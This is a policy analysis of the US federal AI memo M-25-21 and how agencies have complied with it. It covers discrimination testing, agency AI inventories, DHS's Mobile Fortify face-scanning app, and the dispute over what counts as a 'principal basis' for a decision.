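The evidence for a retreat on civil rights is strongest in the requirements on discrimination. M-24-10 required agencies to test rights-impacting AI for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, and to consider whether the model could use other information as a proxy for race, age or another protected trait. Agencies had to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias," and stop using the AI for decisions if they could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination.

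M-25-21's rules on impact assessments and monitoring still cover civil rights, but an agency could follow them without comparing error rates between groups.

Comparing error rates across groups can reveal a gap that the overall rate hides. The hypothetical fraud model wrongly flagged 1,980 of 99,000 honest claims, or 2%. Suppose 80,000 of the honest claims came from one ethnic group and 19,000 from another. The model could have wrongly flagged 800 in the first group and 1,180 in the second, which is 1% against just over 6%, and the overall rate would still be 2%. M-24-10 required the agency to look for such a gap, while M-25-21 leaves it to the agency to do so on its own initiative.

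Friedler and Selbst conclude that Vought probably meant to weaken the protections, not just remove repetition. The words "equity" and "bias" are gone from the text, and the remaining language is about discrimination that is already illegal. They add that the administration takes a narrow view of what is illegal. In Executive Order 14281, Trump rejected the disparate impact doctrine, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. The gap in the fraud example would probably be a disparate impact, so an agency that followed the administration's view might find the gap and still decide that it had no unlawful discrimination to fix.

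The memo is also in some tension with the law behind it. The ACLU noted in its letter that the AI in Government Act required OMB to recommend ways of identifying and mitigating "any discriminatory impact or bias" against legally protected groups. Vought cites the same act but refers only to "unlawful discrimination."

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which had signed the coalition letter, was harsher than the ACLU. In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, Wildgen objected to the loss of explicit language on civil rights enforcement and transparency, which she said "opens the door for faulty and harmful AI." She is right that this language is missing, but her title goes too far. M-25-21 still requires agencies to document effects on civil rights and put civil rights officials on their governance boards, and Wildgen herself calls the memo "strong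 in some areas."

### The case for continuity

Brookings, a think tank, argued that OMB had reinforced the Biden administration's framework rather than dismantled it, so agencies' spending on AI experts and review processes would not be wasted. The texts support this reading on governance, waivers and most of the minimum practices, but the article does not mention notice, the opt-out or discrimination testing, where the differences are greatest. The change is therefore larger for a person whose claim an agency denies than for the agency's compliance staff, whose work would stay much the same.

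Friedler and Selbst also find the continuity more notable than the changes, although they discuss the losses. They attribute the continuity partly to people who served in both administrations, such as Lynne Parker, but mainly to a practical need. A government with thousands of AI uses cannot write a policy for each one, and principles such as "be transparent" are too vague to follow. It needs something in between, which they call an "intermediate instrument," and any administration would have to do a lot of work to replace one from scratch.

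CDT took a similar view of the text but was more worried about whether agencies would follow it. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, CDT policy analyst Quinn Anex-Ries called the memo "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place." He also told MeriTalk that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group then associated with Elon Musk, might already be using AI in ways that broke many of the core requirements. He thought the real test would be whether OMB applied the rules to every agency, including DOGE.

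Goodman (2025), in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, gave a much bleaker assessment of M-25-22, the companion memorandum on purchasing, writing that the administration "all but erases" its predecessor's policy. Her main complaint was that the government had stopped using its buying power to push vendors toward better testing. That may well be right, but it is not evidence that M-25-21 erased M-24-10.

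### A quiet response from industry

On March 12, 2025, before the revision, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, asked OMB to use a single risk framework, limit the required risk-management practices to high-risk uses and simplify impact assessments. BSA (2025) also wanted agencies to be able to use AI that another agency had approved. M-25-21 partly meets these requests. It has one risk category instead of the Biden memo's two, and it tells agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance and streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

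The lost protections should not be blamed on this lobbying. BSA's published summary of its requests does not include dropping notice, the opt-out or discrimination testing. Weber (2025), in *BSA Outlines Proposals for OMB on Federal AI Placement*, quotes the letter as supporting "robust governance measures."

After OMB issued M-25-21, trade associations said little about it publicly. Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council told Washington Technology that the administration was taking "a pro-innovation approach" and should keep drawing on industry's expertise. He did not comment on any particular safeguard.

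M-25-21 does not bind companies, so they had good reason to focus less on it than they later did on GSA's contract clause. *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, a client note on JD Supra, told contractors that much of the earlier framework had survived, and that the government would have to change its purchasing regulations before any AI-specific directives could bind them. Until then, they could expect the safeguards to affect them mainly through requests from individual agencies, such as for testing access or information about training data.

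## Have agencies followed the memo?

Agencies have reported many more uses of AI since M-25-21 came out, though part of the increase comes from changes in what they report. Some agencies had completed the paperwork on safeguards for their high-impact uses soon after the April 2026 deadline, while others were months late. Many uses that look risky are not subject to the safeguards because the agency decided that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision.

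### How much adoption has grown

The 2025 inventories list about 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% increase since 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The increase is 105% if measured from OMB's first 2024 tally of 1,757, but the 69% figure is better because it starts from a more complete count.

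Even the 69% figure probably overstates the growth in AI use. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, said there had been no major change in how much AI it used. She said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that NASA had started to include research and development projects in its list. Excluding NASA, the number of listed uses rose by about 50%.

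The Department of Energy may be a similar case. It reported 340 uses, more than four times its 2024 total. Its inventory also jumped in 2023, which the department attributed to a clarification of what counted as research and development, then fell the next year. Without the two agencies, the rise is about 40%, which is still large for one year.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of how much agencies use AI. One entry can be a chatbot for thousands of employees or a model that a small team is still building. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% of the uses were pilots or had not reached deployment, and agencies had retired about 9% of all entries. The count leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any AI that DOGE has deployed.

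Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. That may be a better measure of how far AI has spread.

Small agencies have lagged behind large ones. Agencies with more than 15,000 employees accounted for 76% of the listed uses, up from 69% a year earlier. They averaged 211 uses each, compared with five for agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Brookings suggests that the gap reflects differences in the agencies' missions and in how much money and staff they can spare for experiments.

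### How many uses agencies call high-impact

In the 2025 inventories, agencies labeled 445 uses (12.3% of the total) high-impact. In 2024, they labeled 351 uses (16.5%) rights-impacting or safety-impacting. NASA's research projects explain some of the drop in share, since NASA has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

Totals can't show whether agencies relabeled particular systems, so Brookings tried to follow individual uses from one year to the next. Many entries had no consistent identifier, so the researchers had to match them by agency and name. They matched more than 1,000 uses, including 207 that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024. Of those 207, 175 (85%) kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Another eight uses gained the label, including some in medical billing and diagnosis.

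This is decent evidence that agencies did not use the new memo to relabel their risky systems wholesale. But the match covers only about 60% of the 351 uses flagged in 2024. Agencies may have ended, renamed or merged the other 144, and outsiders can't tell from the data how many would have kept the label.

Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were Justice Department law enforcement tools, and the 32 included machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the cases, the agency justified the downgrade by saying the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. If agencies applied that wording, they used the wrong test, because Vought's definition says "a principal basis."

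Agencies listed another 110 uses under a category that M-25-21 created for uses presumed high-impact but determined not to be. There is one of these for every four uses labeled high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest inventory of any agency but reported a very small share of high-impact uses, which is surprising given how much of its work concerns health.

Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This is a serious reporting failure, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards were missing, since an agency may have tested a system and left the field blank. The inventories were also due in January 2026, more than two months before agencies had to have the minimum practices in place.

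### What happened at the deadline

A better test came after April 3, 2026, the deadline for agencies to follow the practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared the answers with the agencies' inventories.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
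| Labor | Reported one high-impact use, a tool that strips out personal information, and no non-compliant uses in operation |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
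| Energy | Relabeled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory that did not sort uses by risk |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had not posted an update |

Veterans Affairs had by far the most to do of the agencies that finished. Its high-impact uses include AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. A completed field shows only that the department answered the question, not how good the test or assessment was. Sorelle Friedler, who helped write the Biden-era policy, told FedScoop that the department had explained more in 2024 about how it was protecting veterans. She acknowledged that it might be taking the same care but publishing less about it.

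The two uses that Energy relabeled were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool for building custom versions of it, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision, so Energy may have been correcting a mistake rather than evading the memo.

Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos, where the Energy Department's Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review. The department also listed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. Agencies have had little reason to ask for waivers because it is easier to determine that a tool is not high-impact, and doing so exempts it from all seven required practices at once.

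Some agencies reported no high-impact uses, among them the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA). In September 2026, the SBA's inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying such uses. Bracken reported that the SBA's inventory also omitted the disputed fraud pilot, although the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for fraud prevention in January and announced in July that it was expanding the work.

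Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT was unsympathetic to agencies that missed the deadline, pointing out that they had been working on similar practices since OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024. Homeland Security had a stronger reason than most for missing it, because a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days, but the department had known about the deadline for a year.

### Homeland Security and Mobile Fortify

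The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the hardest test of the memo because it uses AI to find, identify and detain people. Its phone app Mobile Fortify lets agents photograph someone's face or scan their fingerprints and compare them with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using the app in May 2025. According to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), the databases it searches hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

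DHS labeled the app high-impact, as the memo requires. But its January 2026 inventory showed that most of the safeguards did not exist yet, even though agents had been using the app for eight months. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that ICE was still working on an impact assessment and had not identified the app's potential effects. ICE also had not finished its monitoring protocols, and it had no fail-safe and no way for people to appeal.

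None of this broke M-25-21 at the time, because the deadline was two months away. After April 3, ICE had to have the practices in place, obtain a waiver or stop using the app. When FedScoop checked that month, it described the app as still in use, and DHS had published nothing showing that it complied.

DHS posted its update, dated June 12, in July. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that ICE now says "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" for Mobile Fortify. The entry includes no monitoring results or error rate. An error rate would be useful because the more faces a system searches, the more likely it is to find a similar face that belongs to the wrong person.

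It is also unclear who is responsible for the app's accuracy. MeriTalk quoted DHS as saying that ICE "does not own and did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind it. The models are part of matching systems operated by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS. ICE may be relying on CBP's tests, and M-25-21 encourages agencies to reuse one another's work. But the memo also asks for testing that reflects expected real-world results, and a test at an airport desk, with good light and a cooperative traveler, would not show how the system performs on a photograph that an agent takes in the street.

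The rest of the July update was a mixture. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses, of which it has more than 50. It had also made several changes without explanation:

- CBP decided that a mobile identity tool for travelers was not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had already published.
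- ICE moved a license plate reader back to pilot status, which exempts it from most of the practices, although the tool had been operational since September 2025.
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025. The earlier inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.
- ICE retired its "Hurricane Score," which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending.

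DHS's retirement of the score may be an example of the memo working as intended, with an agency dropping a risky tool instead of defending it. This is a guess, because DHS did not say why it retired the score.

Outside reviewers disagree about whether DHS has been open enough, partly because they are asking different questions. EconoTimes reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS has failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards, and that the public cannot judge the risks of particular systems from what DHS has published. An inventory can be complete and still show very little because an agency can answer a question about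 safeguards with "in progress."

### Agencies' own rules and staff

M-25-21 leaves much of the detail to each agency's compliance plan and internal policies, which vary a great deal. The Small Business Administration (SBA) is among the agencies furthest behind. Almost a year after its compliance plan was due, it had not finalized the plan, finished its AI strategy, written a generative AI policy or convened its governance board. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, and its deputy chief information officer, Douglas Robertson, replied that the agency was "actively working" on them.

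DHS has gone further than the memo in some respects. Its internal directive bans some uses, including improper large-scale surveillance and tracking of individuals, whereas M-25-21 bans no category of use. But a revision that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans. Tom Bowman of CDT argued in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) that a rule with a built-in waiver is not a rule. He objected that such a waiver needs no review by the privacy or civil rights offices and never expires.

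Waivers under the new power must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the Chief AI Officer can't use it to waive M-25-21's minimum practices, which have their own waiver process. The power matters most for the bans, which exist only because DHS chose to adopt them.

Other agencies differ in emphasis. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports several approaches that officials described at a conference in October 2026. The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously. The State Department teaches new foreign service officers which AI tools they may use and how.

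Following the memo takes skilled people, and the government has few of them. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal job listings for technical work since 2016, of which just under 3% mentioned AI. Agencies posted 318 AI listings in 2024, during a Biden-era hiring drive. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its analysis in April 2026, they posted only 160 for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. The administration's workforce cuts in early 2025 also fell hard on recent hires, who are easier to dismiss and included many of the AI specialists. Brookings could not determine how many of these specialists left.

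The shortage affects the safeguards because an agency needs its own experts to judge whether a vendor's test was sound. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave details. The administration has started a two-year program, the U.S. Tech Force, to bring in people from industry. Brookings thinks such programs help but also wants more permanent staff.

### The dispute over "principal basis"

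Most of the arguments about compliance concern the phrase "principal basis." If an AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision, the agency does not have to follow any of the seven practices, however sensitive the subject. DHS used this reasoning for most of the 46 active uses that it presumed high-impact in January 2026 and then exempted. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help ICE officers find people. DHS said the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and that officers review the leads before acting.

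OPM's August 2026 memo on hiring makes the most careful case for reading the term "high-impact" narrowly. Kupor, OPM's director, wanted agencies to use more AI because hiring was too slow. Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that hiring took 87 days on average, against a target of 80. He blamed incentives. An HR employee who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, while other people get the benefits. He said agencies had responded by assuming that any AI in hiring was high-impact.

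Kupor reasons that the basis of a decision is whatever justifies it. An applicant qualifies for a job because of the experience on the résumé and the requirements in the announcement. If an AI finds the relevant lines and an official then reads the application, checks it against the requirements and decides, the justification is in the application, and the AI has saved the official some searching. Kupor stresses that human oversight does not by itself exempt a use, so the official's signature is not enough. The official must have done work that would support the decision without the AI.

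On this basis, OPM considers four kinds of use generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a final offer, and analyzing completed hiring. These can include even a tool that scores and ranks candidates, if each score can be traced to the applicant's own answers and an official can confirm that it is correct.

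Résumé screening avoids high-impact status only if the official reviews the whole package and is someone who "would reach the same result on review of the source documents themselves." The agency must also check the AI's accuracy by sampling, paying particular attention to recommendations that would remove an applicant. The use is high-impact if officials merely ratify the AI's output or restate its reasons without checking them. Applicants keep their existing protections, such as veterans' preference and any right to have a decision reconsidered. OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but the views are OPM's, and each agency must still make and document its own determination.

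Anex-Ries thought the guidance was a step forward overall because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not count as high-impact. An AI that summarizes candidates and recommends some of them will probably affect who gets the job, even if the official could justify the choice from the file. If two applicants are both qualified on paper, the official may choose the one with the better summary. The file would support either choice, so it can't show that the AI made no difference.

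Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, goes further, arguing that people cannot judge independently of an output they have already seen, because it stays in their minds and becomes part of the basis for what they do next. This is too broad as a general rule. It would make nearly any AI that informs a sensitive decision high-impact, and Vought's footnote expressly allows for AI that plays a part in a decision without being a principal basis for it. Froude also writes that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact. That is true of some tools, but DHS did classify Mobile Fortify as high-impact.

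Her best example, which doesn't depend on the psychology, is the automated towers along the border that scan for people and alert agents when they detect someone. DHS denies that the towers are high-impact, since the AI only tells agents that something is there. But agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so an alert is often the basis for sending them to one place rather than another. DHS could still argue that sending agents to look has no significant effect until they stop someone, and the memo doesn't settle this.

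Friedler would replace the test with a simpler one: whether the AI plays any part in the decision-making process. Officials would find this much easier to apply, and it would close the loophole. But it would also cover many minor uses, such as a search tool that a caseworker opens once, and agencies already struggle to document their high-impact uses.

An agency could narrow the disagreement by having a second official decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's output. If the two officials' decisions matched, that would lend some support to Kupor's claim that the official would have reached the same decision without the AI. If they often differed, the agency would know that the tool was influencing outcomes. OPM asks for sampling to check accuracy, but not for this comparison.

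Independent review also limits how much time the AI can save. Suppose 600 people apply for a job and an official needs 10 minutes to assess each application, or 100 hours in all. If the AI finds the relevant passages but the official still reads everything, the time might fall to six minutes each, or 60 hours. If the official only glances at the AI's recommendation, it might take one minute each, or 10 hours. Glancing at the recommendation saves the most time, but by Kupor's account, that kind of review makes the tool high-impact.

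Staff cuts will push agencies toward the quicker kind of review. Will reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told the October conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore." Rojas was talking about AI agents in IT, which he would give minimal privileges and monitor continuously, and a CBP official at the same event favored keeping humans involved. But hiring offices face the same shortage, and an agency that no longer has enough people to read applications cannot rely on their independent review to exempt its screening tool.
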